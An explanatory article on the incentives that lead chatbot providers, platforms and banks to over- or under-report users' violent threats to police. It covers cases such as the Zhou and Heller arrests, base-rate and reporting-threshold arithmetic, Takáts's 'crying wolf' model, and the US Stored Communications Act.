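# Why companies report too many or too few of their users' threats to the authorities: liability, legal protection and reputation

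## What happens when a company reports a user to the authorities?

Companies that run chatbots, social platforms and banks, called providers here, keep records of what their customers write and do. Sometimes those records suggest that a customer is about to hurt someone, and the provider has to decide whether to tell the police, usually on partial evidence and often quickly. A report, or referral, is information about a user that a provider sends on its own initiative to the police or to a body that passes it to them. Banks have to file reports when they suspect crime, and American platforms have to report child sexual abuse material they find. Providers have had far more discretion over threats of violence typed into a chatbot, and fear of a lawsuit or a bad headline can push them towards silence or towards reporting almost everything.

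Reporting a user is a provider's most drastic option. The provider can also ignore the conversation, warn the user, or close the account. If the danger is to the user, it can point them to a crisis line. Gizmodo described OpenAI's ChatGPT as steering people who write about hurting themselves towards real-world help, while conversations about harming others go to a human reviewer who may call the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a gentler way to involve outsiders, by alerting parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. Most bans for violence involve only the company and the user.

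### One report, from chat to arrest

In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT about a girlfriend who had just left him after six months. The messages moved on to rape, murder and suicide. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story, gives the most complete account of what happened next, and OpenAI's general description of its procedure covers the steps inside the company.

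OpenAI monitors what its users write with several kinds of software, including classifiers (programs that score text for signs of a given kind of content) and reasoning models. This is the only step that covers every user. When the software flags something, a trained employee reads the exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the person's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to colleagues who assess the risk against structured criteria, with mental-health and behavioural experts advising on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time.

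Zhou had stated nearly all of them. "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month," he wrote. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that Zhou noted the places his former girlfriend went, talked of waiting in a gym car park and shooting her if she turned him down, and claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun.

The next step is disclosure, where the provider hands over the user's words and enough information to find the person. OpenAI went to the FBI. American privacy law generally bars companies from volunteering private conversations, with exceptions that include emergencies threatening death or serious injury. OpenAI (2025) applies a similar test when governments request user data, which it provides only under valid legal process or on a good-faith belief that such an emergency exists. These requests are separate from the reports a company makes on its own initiative.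 OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026.

In May, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County sheriff two months of Zhou's messages to ChatGPT, without its replies. Deputies then judged how serious the messages were and decided how to respond. The officer who read them saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Deputies went to check on Zhou's former girlfriend, who was 21. She told them that Zhou had been jealous and controlling, that she had broken up with him by phone because she was afraid to do it in person, and that he had since kept contacting her from numbers generated by apps. She had saved screenshots. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026), investigators compared the chats with the messages he had sent her. They arrested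 him that month.

If 박 is right that Zhou made the end-of-the-month threat in March, his deadline had passed weeks before local police had the file. The published accounts do not establish whether the software flagged him late or whether the reviewers or the FBI were slow.

The other problem is that the chatbot's half of the conversation is missing. The same thing happened in Brazil, where information from OpenAI passed through the FBI to the Ministry of Justice and led to the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the farmer's lawyer denies he is guilty and objects that investigators received only his queries. The chatbot's replies matter to a defence because they can show whether the user was playing out a story or the chatbot was leading him on. They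 can also embarrass the company. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that the firm was reluctant to volunteer evidence that reflected poorly on its product, in an article The Star ran as *When chatbots are used to plan violence*. That reluctance could explain why the replies were left out, but so could an ordinary privacy rule of disclosing as little as possible, and neither case shows which explanation is right.

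The process can move much faster. On 26 September 2026 Carli Michelle Heller, also in Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. According to the arrest report, as described in TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the safety system flagged the entry, a human reviewer judged it a credible threat and told law enforcement, and deputies visited her home and detained her. She faced a felony charge within about a week. She said she used Claude like a diary, and Wilkins (2026) observed in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she was apparently unaware that employees could read it.

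### The four outcomes, and who pays for each

A provider deciding whether to report a user can make two kinds of error. It can fail to report a real danger that it could have reported (a missed threat, or false negative), or it can report someone who posed no danger and committed no offence (a false report, or false positive).

| | Potential victims | The user | Police | The provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
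| Real danger reported | Gain protection, if police act in time | Loses privacy, perhaps liberty | Spend time on a real case | Pays for review; its chat logs may become evidence |
| Real danger missed | Suffer the attack | Often ends up dead or in prison | Investigate a crime they might have prevented | Faces lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Harmless user reported | No effect | Faces a police visit, sometimes worse | Lose hours | Pays little, unless the user objects in public or in court |
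| Harmless user left alone | No effect | At most, a stranger has read the messages | No effect | Pays for review, if anyone looked |

Zhou belongs in the first row because he had been harassing a real woman and pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. Because he was caught, he lost his job and faced a $100,000 bond. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* gives his sentence as eight years' probation with two years of electronic monitoring. Even so, nobody can show that he would have killed her, and his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

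Missed threats are easier to classify, because the attack happened. On New Year's Day 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier from Colorado, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the blast injured seven people. Five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT how much of the explosive Tannerite he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. An OpenAI investigator looked up his chats only after police named him. The company then built an internal channel that brings worrying activity to its investigators. Later it banned a user but did not report them to the authorities. That user went on to kill eight people in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia, and the province is suing OpenAI.

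Private plaintiffs also sue companies. In a complaint filed in April 2026, a woman identified as Doe alleges that OpenAI fed her stalker's delusions. Watwe's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists negligence and failure to warn among her claims.

False reports are harder to identify, because once police step in early, an attack they prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen. OpenAI told the New York Times that it worried about sending police after people who had done nothing, because an interrogation is so distressing. The farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody, and police released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He belongs in the first row of the table if he is guilty and in the third if his lawyer is right. Heller is also hard to place. A diary entry sounds like venting, but Slashdot's *Anthropic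 Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes Tom's Hardware as saying that she allegedly mentioned acquiring a new gun.

### Why most flags are wrong

Reporting is difficult mainly because very few chatbot users are planning an attack. The base rate is the share of all users, or of all flagged cases, that are really dangerous. The hit rate is the share of reports that turn out to concern a real danger or offence. When the base rate is tiny, even a very accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

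The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 120 of them, or 1 in 10 million, are planning an attack. Its detector flags 90% of those 120 people and 0.01% of everyone else, so it flags 108 people who are planning attacks and about 120,000 who are not. If the provider forwarded every flag to the police, about one report in 1,100 would be a real case.

In general, with a base rate b, a detector that catches a share s of real cases and flags a share f of harmless users has

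hit rate = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When b is this small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so catching more attackers barely raises the hit rate. A detector that found all 120 would raise it from 0.09% to 0.10%. Cutting the false flags to a tenth would raise it to about 0.9%, but there would still be more than a hundred wrong flags for each right one.

This is why providers have people review flagged users before reporting them to the police. The software gives reviewers a much narrower group to start from, since a flagged user in the example is about 9,000 times more likely to be dangerous than a random one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers pass on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. Police would then receive about 97 real reports and 1,200 false ones, so about 7.5% of the reports would be real. For half of them to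 be real, reviewers would have to pass on fewer than one in a thousand of the harmless users flagged.

Those reviewer figures are probably too optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that mistakes at the two stages are unrelated. A conversation that misleads the software would often mislead a person too. Marple gave the New York Times some likely examples: people writing fiction, people indulging a fantasy, and researchers who invent believable threats to see how a chatbot handles them.

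Workload is also a limit. At ten minutes each, reviewing 120,000 flags would take about 20,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 500 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

Reviewers cannot catch attackers whom the software never flags. The software misses 12 attackers in the example, and the reviewers misjudge another 11. Reviewers also cannot see an account that nobody has connected to the user. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president writing to Canada's AI minister, acknowledged that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

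The facts that settle a case are usually outside the chat. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that judging a threat means finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to carry it out. In Zhou's case, the best evidence was on his former girlfriend's phone, which OpenAI could not see. Marple concludes that police should decide which threats are credible. But Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, warned that more reports might overwhelm law enforcement, which can do little with information that is not "timely, relevant and actionable". Police can investigate in person, but leaving the judgement to them would also send them the 120,000 false flags. Some filtering by the provider seems unavoidable, and the argument is about how much.

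### Too much, too little

How much a provider filters depends on its reporting threshold, the probability of real danger above which it reports a user. Calibrated reporting uses the threshold that results in the least total harm, counting the victims of attacks nobody stopped, the users whom police visit needlessly, the officers' time and everyone else affected. Over-reporting means using a lower threshold, and under-reporting means using a higher one.

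Under these definitions, mistakes alone do not show that a provider has set its threshold wrong. Even a provider with the right threshold sends false reports and misses threats, because its information is poor. No reporting threshold would have caught the 12 undetected attackers in the example, because the provider never flagged them.

A low hit rate does not prove over-reporting either. Whether finding 97 attackers justifies 1,200 needless police visits depends on how bad a visit is compared with an attack. The hit rate is also an average over all reports, while the threshold concerns the weakest report the provider will send, so a provider with a respectable hit rate could still be sending many reports that have almost no chance of identifying an attacker.

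The number of reports is even less informative, because it depends on the number of users, the base rate and the quality of the software as well as the threshold for reporting. If the hypothetical chatbot doubled its users, its reports would double without any change in policy. A provider that sends only twenty reports a year may still be over-reporting if its reviewers forward whatever frightens them.

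OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo noted that OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations were behind the figure or how many referrals led to arrests or charges, and gave no figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI linked to two news stories as support. One was about the Brazilian case, in which the suspect was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so the arrest was around 20 June, before the quarter began. The other was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, the town where Berrien places Zhou in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. If it is Zhou's case, the report to the FBI also came before July.

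In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual exploitation, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs. That is roughly 300 times as many per quarter as the 200 reports about violence. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI under-reports violence or over-reports child abuse. An abusive image is normally an offence in itself, and software can match it against known files, whereas a violent sentence is at best a clue to what someone may do later. The number of offenders is also not the number of reports, because OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or one piece of content, and the total includes supplements to earlier reports.

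## How do penalties and immunities change what a company reports?

A provider's reporting threshold depends on what its two possible errors cost. Suppose a reviewer puts the probability that a user is really dangerous at p. If the provider stays silent, it pays the cost of a missed threat, M, with probability p. If it reports, it pays the cost of a false report, F, with probability 1 − p. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

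p × M > (1 − p) × F

which gives a threshold of

p* = F / (F + M)

The cut-off for reporting depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Machine-learning researchers use this rule to set the cut-off for software when some errors are worse than others, as *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* describes, and medical statisticians use it for treatment decisions. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, so a patient should have the procedure only if the risk exceeds 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The ratio can also be worked out from the cut-off. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below it, must think a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy. By the same arithmetic,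 a provider that reports users at a risk of 5% or higher is treating a missed threat as 19 times as bad as a false report.

M is easy to overstate because it is only the harm that a report would have prevented, which is less than the harm of the attack whenever police might fail to stop it. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, officers had already made several mental-health calls to the attacker's home and had seized firearms, which the lawful owner then petitioned to get back. If police could use a report to stop only one attack in five, M would be about a fifth of the harm of an attack.

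### The same formula with different people's costs

Calibrated reporting requires weighing everyone's losses, but a provider without outside incentives weighs only its own. The numbers below are invented and their units are arbitrary.

| Whose costs | M | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society: everyone affected | 1,000 | 10 | about 1% |
| Unregulated provider: no duty to report, no immunity | 5 | 10 | about 67% |
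| Pressured provider: heavy fine for a miss, full immunity for reporting | 500 | 0.1 | about 0.02% |

For society, M (the harm from a missed threat) is large because people die in attacks, and F (the harm from a mistaken report) includes a frightening police visit and the officers' time. The unregulated provider bears little of either. The victims are mostly strangers to it, so a missed threat causes it some embarrassment, while a user it wrongly reports might sue or complain in public. It therefore reports only when the danger is at least twice as likely to be real as not. The pressured provider is fined for failing to report and loses only a few minutes of staff time on a mistaken report, so it reports even a user who has a one in 5,000 chance of being dangerous.

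The imaginary chatbot from the previous section had 120 users planning attacks. The danger was real in about 0.09% of its unread flags and 7.5% of the cases its reviewers passed on. Under society's threshold, the provider should report the reviewed cases to the police but not the unread flags. An unregulated provider would report hardly any cases, even after review. A pressured provider would report the average flag unread, because the probability that the danger is real is more than four times its threshold.

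Multiplying the errors by their costs gives the total bill for each policy, leaving out the cost of reading the flags:

| Policy | Harm to everyone | Cost to the unregulated provider | Cost to the pressured provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report nobody | 120,000 | 600 | 60,000 |
| Report the cases reviewers pass on | 35,000 | 12,115 | 11,620 |
| Report every flag unread | 1,212,000 | 1,200,060 | 18,000 |

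With these numbers, forwarding every flag does ten times as much harm as reporting nobody. The pressured provider would still rather forward every flag than report nobody, because it bears almost none of the harm from the 120,000 visits.

Having staff read the flags first saves the pressured provider 6,380 units, or about 0.05 per flag. If reading a flag costs more than that, the provider will send them all unread. Counting everyone affected, reading is worth up to about 0.7 per flag. So over a wide range of review costs, society would benefit from having someone read the flags, but the provider would rather leave that to the police.

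If the unregulated provider in the table faced only the heavy fine, its threshold would be 10/(10 + 500), or about 2%. If it had only the immunity, its threshold would be 0.1/(0.1 + 5), also about 2%. Either measure alone brings the threshold close to society's 1%, but both together put it about fifty times below that level. The two results match so closely because of the invented numbers, but in general a fine and an immunity for reporting both lower the threshold, and their effects multiply. An immunity for staying silent raises the threshold by lowering M.

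A law can get the reporting threshold right without making a company liable for all the harm its errors cause. A provider with M = 5 and F = 0.05 would report a user once the chance of an attack reached about 1%, even though an attack would cost the provider almost nothing. But it would have very little reason to spend money finding out which users are dangerous.

### Reputation

Bad publicity acts like a fine, and it falls more heavily on companies that fail to report a threat than on those that make a false report. After an attack, investigators and journalists go through the attacker's accounts, and they are likely to find out if a provider saw warning signs and did not report them. False reports rarely become public. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, read 27 public documents from six American AI companies and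 found none that promised to tell users after reporting them. A person whom police visit and then leave alone may never learn who reported them, and has little reason to publicise the visit.

Some false reports become public. A bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former US Senate majority leader, for money laundering, and the Wall Street Journal covered it. Reports that lead to arrests also get attention, whether or not the danger was real. When Anthropic reported Carli Heller over her Claude diary, The Next Web's headline was *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). The article wasn't about a false report. A headline like that alarms other customers because the company reads and reports what users write at all, even when it is right to do so.

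That makes it a different kind of cost from F. Call it K, a cost the provider pays for every report, true or false. Reporting is now worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F + K, and the threshold becomes

p* = (F + K) / (F + M)

If K is 3, the unregulated provider's reporting threshold rises from 67% to 87%. If K reaches 5, equal to M, the provider reports nobody, not even a user it is certain will attack.

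The size of K for a chatbot company is uncertain. Diab expects that people who fear a police report will change what they tell a chatbot or stop confiding in it. Cheon and colleagues cite indirect evidence that after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and so did searches for terms that people thought might interest the government. Those studies concern state surveillance, and they don't measure whether people cancel subscriptions.

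Reputation therefore discourages reporting at some times and encourages it at others. Before any attack, a company worries more about K than about M, which seems remote. After an attack makes the news, M rises sharply. If it went from 5 to 200 for the unregulated provider with K at 3, the threshold would drop from 87% to about 6%, although the company had learned nothing new about any of its users. A provider guided by reputation alone would probably report too little for years and then far more after its first disaster. Whether its threshold ends up above or below society's depends on how much M rises.

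A company can also be the potential victim. In August 2026 a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, recounts that Anthropic told San Francisco police and banned the account. The user said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Here the provider's M is close to society's, because the people killed would be its own staff. Despite this strong incentive to report, Anthropic did not contact the police until Tuesday morning about messages sent the previous Friday afternoon.

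### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

So far each report has stood alone. But police have limited time, and a weak report takes some of it away from a strong one. The economist Előd Takáts worked out what this does to the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that banks must file. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, imagines one bank, one authority and one transfer of money, and the game has five steps:

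1. Chance decides whether the transfer is money laundering or legal. Legal is more likely.
2. The bank decides whether to examine the transfer, at a cost. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, which is right more often than not but never certain.
3. A bank that has examined the transfer decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. A bank that hasn't looked cannot file.
4. The authority sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
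5. If the authority proves laundering and the bank had not reported the transfer, it fines the bank.

The fine depends on the outcome because the authority can't check the bank's judgement. That judgement rests on what the bank's staff knew about a customer at the time, which nobody can reconstruct later and a short report can't fully convey. The bank isn't fined for reporting a legal transfer.

Takáts solves the model in symbols, but it is easier to follow with numbers, which are again invented. We assume that 10% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 50% after a high signal and about 1.2% after a low one. Examining a transfer costs the bank twice as much as filing a report. We also assume that investigation costs enough that, when the chance of laundering is 50%, the authority does best to put in just enough effort to have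 an 80% chance of finding the truth. With the same investigation costs, when the chance of laundering is 1.2%, it does best to put in only enough effort for about a 2% chance of finding the truth.

If fines are very low, the bank doesn't check transfers and reports nothing. The authority then has to treat every transfer alike, and it proves about 16% of the laundering.

When the fine is between roughly 1,240 and 4,200 times the cost of filing a report, the bank examines the transfer and reports it only if the signal is high. The authority can then concentrate on those reports, and proves about 72% of the laundering.

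A still higher fine can make the bank report even transfers with a low signal. Such a transfer has a 1.2% chance of being illegal, and if it is, the authority has a 2% chance of finding out. A bank that didn't report these transfers could therefore expect to pay the fine on about one in 4,200 of them. When the fine is more than 4,200 times the cost of filing, filing is cheaper, so the bank reports every transfer. The authority then learns no more than it would from no reports at all, and the share of laundering it proves falls back to 16%. Everyone is worse off than with no fine, because the bank is paying to examine transfers and write reports that help nobody.

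Takáts calls this rise and fall the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics on which higher tax rates first raise revenue and later reduce it. The threshold formula also fits this pattern. M is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority catches the omission, K is the cost of filing and F is zero, so p* = K/M. Raising the fine lowers p*. Once p* falls below 1.2%, the probability of laundering after a low signal, the bank reports ordinary transfers as well.

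His main proposal is to lower the fines, because the banks are informants and frightening them distorts what they report. This departs from the argument economists often make for heavy penalties, which is that they deter crime. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, since the authority will investigate more serious crimes harder anyway, which already makes the bank more likely to be fined. On this view, the higher fines that followed the Patriot Act, the American law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, were an understandable mistake. He also suggests a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record.

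His other proposal is to charge the bank a fee for each report. The fine must be high enough to make the bank examine transfers but low enough to stop it reporting all of them, and sometimes no fine does both. In the example, a suitable fine exists only while examining a transfer costs no more than 7.2 times as much as filing a report. If software cut the filing cost to a tenth, examining would cost 20 times as much as filing, and any fine big enough to make the bank examine transfers would also make it report every one. A fee would make filing more expensive again, and would make the bank pay for the attention its report takes from other banks' reports. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole and still keep the incentive. Takáts (2011), the version published in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*, kept both the lower fines and the fee.

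A fee of about 4.9 units per report would raise the pressured provider's threshold from 0.02% to 1%. Cutting M from 500 to about 10 would do the same, but it would leave the provider with far less reason to look for dangerous users. The fee is safe only alongside a substantial penalty, because the same fee would raise the threshold of the unregulated provider, whose M is 5, above 99%.

### Does the model fit chatbots?

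Some of Takáts's assumptions suit banks better than chatbot companies, and some are doubtful even for banks.

In one model of bank reporting, a false report costs the bank only the paperwork. dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* that false reports can also seriously damage a bank's reputation. The damage is probably greater for a chatbot company, because its users confide in it. This discourages false reports, so a penalty for failing to report that would make banks send the police far too many reports might lead chatbot companies to send a sensible number.

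The assumption that a report is only a yes or no also looks too strong. In Darren Zhou's case, local police received two months of his messages. An officer can tell a plan from venting by reading such messages, so police would still learn something from a flood of chat reports, but they would need hours to find the plans. In the model, reports also stop being informative suddenly, because there are only two signals. Real suspicion comes in degrees, and a provider that lowers its threshold adds slightly weaker cases each time, so the damage builds gradually and is harder to notice.

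Probably the most important assumption is that nobody can check the informant's judgement afterwards. A chatbot provider keeps the conversation, so a regulator could later read almost exactly what the reviewer read and judge whether the decision was reasonable. The regulator could then penalise careless decisions instead of bad outcomes, which would remove much of the reason for reporting everyone. It would still have to guard against hindsight, because a vague remark looks like a warning to someone who knows that a shooting followed.

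Criminals in Takáts's model don't react to being watched, but real criminals do. In dalla Pellegrina and colleagues' model, launderers weigh the gain from a transfer against the chance that the bank will report them, so a rule that produces more errors can still prevent more crime. The researchers concluded from Italian data that false reports had probably risen and missed cases had fallen, though they inferred the fall in missed cases from their theory. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and not only to more poor ones. This doesn't refute Takáts, since in his model pressure improves information up to a point, but it does show that a rising number of reports doesn't prove banks are crying wolf. The deterrent effect is less clear for violence,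 because someone planning an attack who learns that staff read the chats may stop typing about it without giving up the plan.

Takáts models a single bank, but real banks compete for customers. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models competing banks that pool what they know about risk. Each bank pays for the investigations its own warnings trigger and may lose a customer to a rival, while all the banks share the benefit of catching criminals. Each bank therefore has an incentive to understate risk, which grows with competition. In the paper's simulations, forcing banks to share everything achieved 56% of the best possible welfare, compared with 54% when they worked separately. Rewarding banks for the accuracy of the probabilities they reported achieved 87%. The simulations illustrate a theory and don't measure real banks, but they give a reason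 to doubt that regulated companies always report too much.

### The incentive not to look

The threshold formula assumes that the provider already has a probability p. Getting one requires scanning conversations and reading the flags, and the provider chooses how much of that to do.

In Takáts's model, a bank is fined for missing a case whether or not it looked, so a moderate fine makes it look. Many other duties begin only when a company knows something. American platforms, for example, must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it. The law firm Traverse Legal, in *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?*, warns AI companies that inspecting prompts may therefore trigger a duty to report. It advises them to plan inspection and compliance together, and says that the duty is no reason to avoid safety measures. But a company that doesn't inspect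 can avoid the duty and the penalties for breaking it, which gives it a financial reason not to look.

Suppose the pressured provider described earlier loses 500 for each threat it knew about but did not report, and only 5, in embarrassment, for each threat it never saw. If it runs its detector and forwards every flag unread, it loses about 12,000 on false reports and 60 on the 12 attackers the software missed. If its staff read the flags first, it loses at least 5,680, mostly in fines for the 11 real cases they misjudge. If it switches the detector off, it misses all 120 attackers but loses only 600. A heavier fine for known cases makes switching off the detector more attractive, the opposite of what the lawmaker wanted.

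Companies have other reasons to look for threats, such as catching fraud, protecting their staff and avoiding the accusation that they chose not to know. OpenAI scans everybody's conversations, though it has no general duty to do so. These motives are weakest at small companies that few journalists have heard of. Searching also intrudes on the privacy of users, nearly all of whom are harmless, so the most thorough search isn't the best one. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* proposes requiring chatbot providers to publish and follow a policy on violent planning, with no general duty to monitor. That would protect privacy, but it would also leave providers free to monitor less.

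### Banning as a cheap substitute

Instead of ignoring a threat or reporting it to the police, a company can close the user's account. It loses one customer, but it needs no legal analysis, gives nobody a reason to sue over a police visit, and can say that it acted.

Suppose that a ban costs the unregulated provider 0.05 and halves the embarrassment of a later attack, from 5 to 2.5. Banning then beats doing nothing whenever p is above 2%. Telling the police as well is worthwhile only if p × 2.5 exceeds (1 − p) × 10, which means p must be above 80%, up from 67% without the ban. So the provider bans users with p between 2% and 80% but doesn't report them. If a ban reduced the harm to society by only a twentieth, from 1,000 to 950, society's threshold for reporting would stay close to 1%, so society would want all of those users reported.

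A ban may be a proportionate response to a user who is venting, and it is much less disruptive than a police visit. Cheon and colleagues recommend warnings, account restrictions and referrals to counselling for most worrying conversations. They make an exception for concrete preparation, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location, because a person who has got that far can carry on without the account. A ban also stops the provider from seeing what the person does next, unless it notices them coming back.

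OpenAI suspended the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account about eight months before the killings. Cheon and colleagues stress that software had detected the conversations and people had reviewed them, so the decision not to tell the police depended on where the company had set its threshold. The suspension became evidence against the company because it showed that staff had thought the user dangerous enough to remove. Other providers can now expect a ban to add to their embarrassment if the user goes on to attack. That makes banning without reporting less appealing and gives a nervous provider one more reason to report everyone it bans to the police.

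## What does the law require, allow and forbid when a user threatens violence?

No statute in the United States or Canada requires a provider to report a user who threatens violence. In the European Union, failing to report one may be illegal. In China, providers must look for threats as well as report them.

In the threshold formula, a penalty for silence raises M (the cost of a missed threat), a penalty for disclosure raises F (the cost of a false report), and legal protection for reporting lowers F. Several countries have more than one of these rules, so the same provider can face pressure both to report and to stay silent.

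### The United States allows a report in an emergency

No American statute requires a provider to tell the police about a threat of violence, however credible it is. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, concluded that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and would have broken no American one. The federal crime of concealing a felony doesn't create a duty to report threats either, because it requires a felony that has already happened and some act to hide it. Courts have, however, required some professionals, such as therapists, to warn potential victims.

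The main statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages to reveal their contents unless an exception applies. Under the emergency exception, section 2702(b)(8), a provider may give messages to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Section 2702(c)(4) applies the same test to records such as a user's name and address.

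Congress loosened that test in 2002. The 2001 version required a reasonable belief in "immediate" danger, but Congress dropped the word "immediate" and required only a good-faith belief. OpenAI's test, an "imminent and credible" risk, therefore looks stricter than the statute. But the emergency must still require disclosure "without delay", so a vague worry about what a user might do next year would probably not qualify.

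The Act doesn't say how likely an attack must be. Its exception covers *danger*. Only 7.5% of the cases that the imaginary chatbot's reviewers passed on were real, but a 7.5% chance of a killing is a danger by any ordinary standard. The better reading therefore seems to be that the exception leaves room for a threshold far below 50%. Hardly any of those cases would qualify if the provider had to believe that the user would really attack. It is much harder to apply the exception to a flagged conversation that nobody has read, because the provider has no belief about that user, in good faith or otherwise.

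Under section 2707, a user can sue a provider that knowingly or intentionally breaks the Act and recover at least $1,000, although some courts first require proof of actual loss. Section 2707(e) gives the provider a complete defence, including against claims under other laws, if it relied in good faith on a statutory authorisation. In *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected a customer's suit against Verizon, which had given police his records after an officer sent it an emergency form.

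A provider that makes an honest mistake therefore owes almost nothing under this Act, while a careless one could owe a lot. If the imaginary chatbot's provider forwarded its 120,000 harmless flags unread and lost the defence, the minimum damages would come to $120 million. By the standards of the previous section this is a rather good incentive, because it protects reports that somebody has thought about and discourages bulk forwarding, but it does nothing about providers that fail to report threats.

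The emergency exception also covers only disclosures to a governmental entity, which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. Read literally, it doesn't let an American provider send a user's messages straight to foreign police. The provider could still give them the user's name, because the Act restricts the disclosure of records only when they go to American authorities. The limit on messages may be one reason OpenAI's information about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI.

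### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

All of this assumes that the 1986 Act covers chatbot companies. The Act applies to electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and to remote computing services, which store or process data for the public.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers chatbots and that both the prompts and the replies count as contents. To the objection that nobody is at the other end of the conversation, she answers that the same is true of visiting a website, and that courts have treated the traffic between a visitor and a web server as electronic communications for more than 20 years. She also cites a warrant for ChatGPT records in which a Homeland Security agent relied on the Act, though she concedes that he may have just copied his usual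 template. Lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many AI chatbots are probably covered in both categories.

The strongest reason to doubt that the Act covers chatbot companies is how they use the chats. The Act protects data held by a remote computing service only if the provider isn't authorised to read it for purposes beyond storage and processing. Chatbot companies scan conversations for safety, and many train new models on them. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could use customers' content for their own business purposes, and the state's supreme court agreed to review the ruling. Even if the Act applies, section 2702(b)(3) allows disclosure with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient, so a chatbot company could argue that it was the recipient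 or that users consented when they accepted its terms.

If the Act doesn't apply, a provider may report on weaker evidence if its privacy promises and state law allow it. But users would lose their federal right to sue, and the provider would lose the defence designed for this situation. A cautious company will probably act as if the Act applies, as OpenAI does when it requires governments that ask for chats to get a warrant or show that there is an emergency.

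### American bills in 2026

Lawmakers have reacted to chatbot-linked violence mostly by regulating how the chatbot responds. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that had enacted laws on companion chatbots by the middle of the year. All twelve require the operator to refer suicidal users to help such as the 988 crisis line. Connecticut and Rhode Island also require this for users who talk of harming others, but referring a user to a helpline doesn't involve telling the police.

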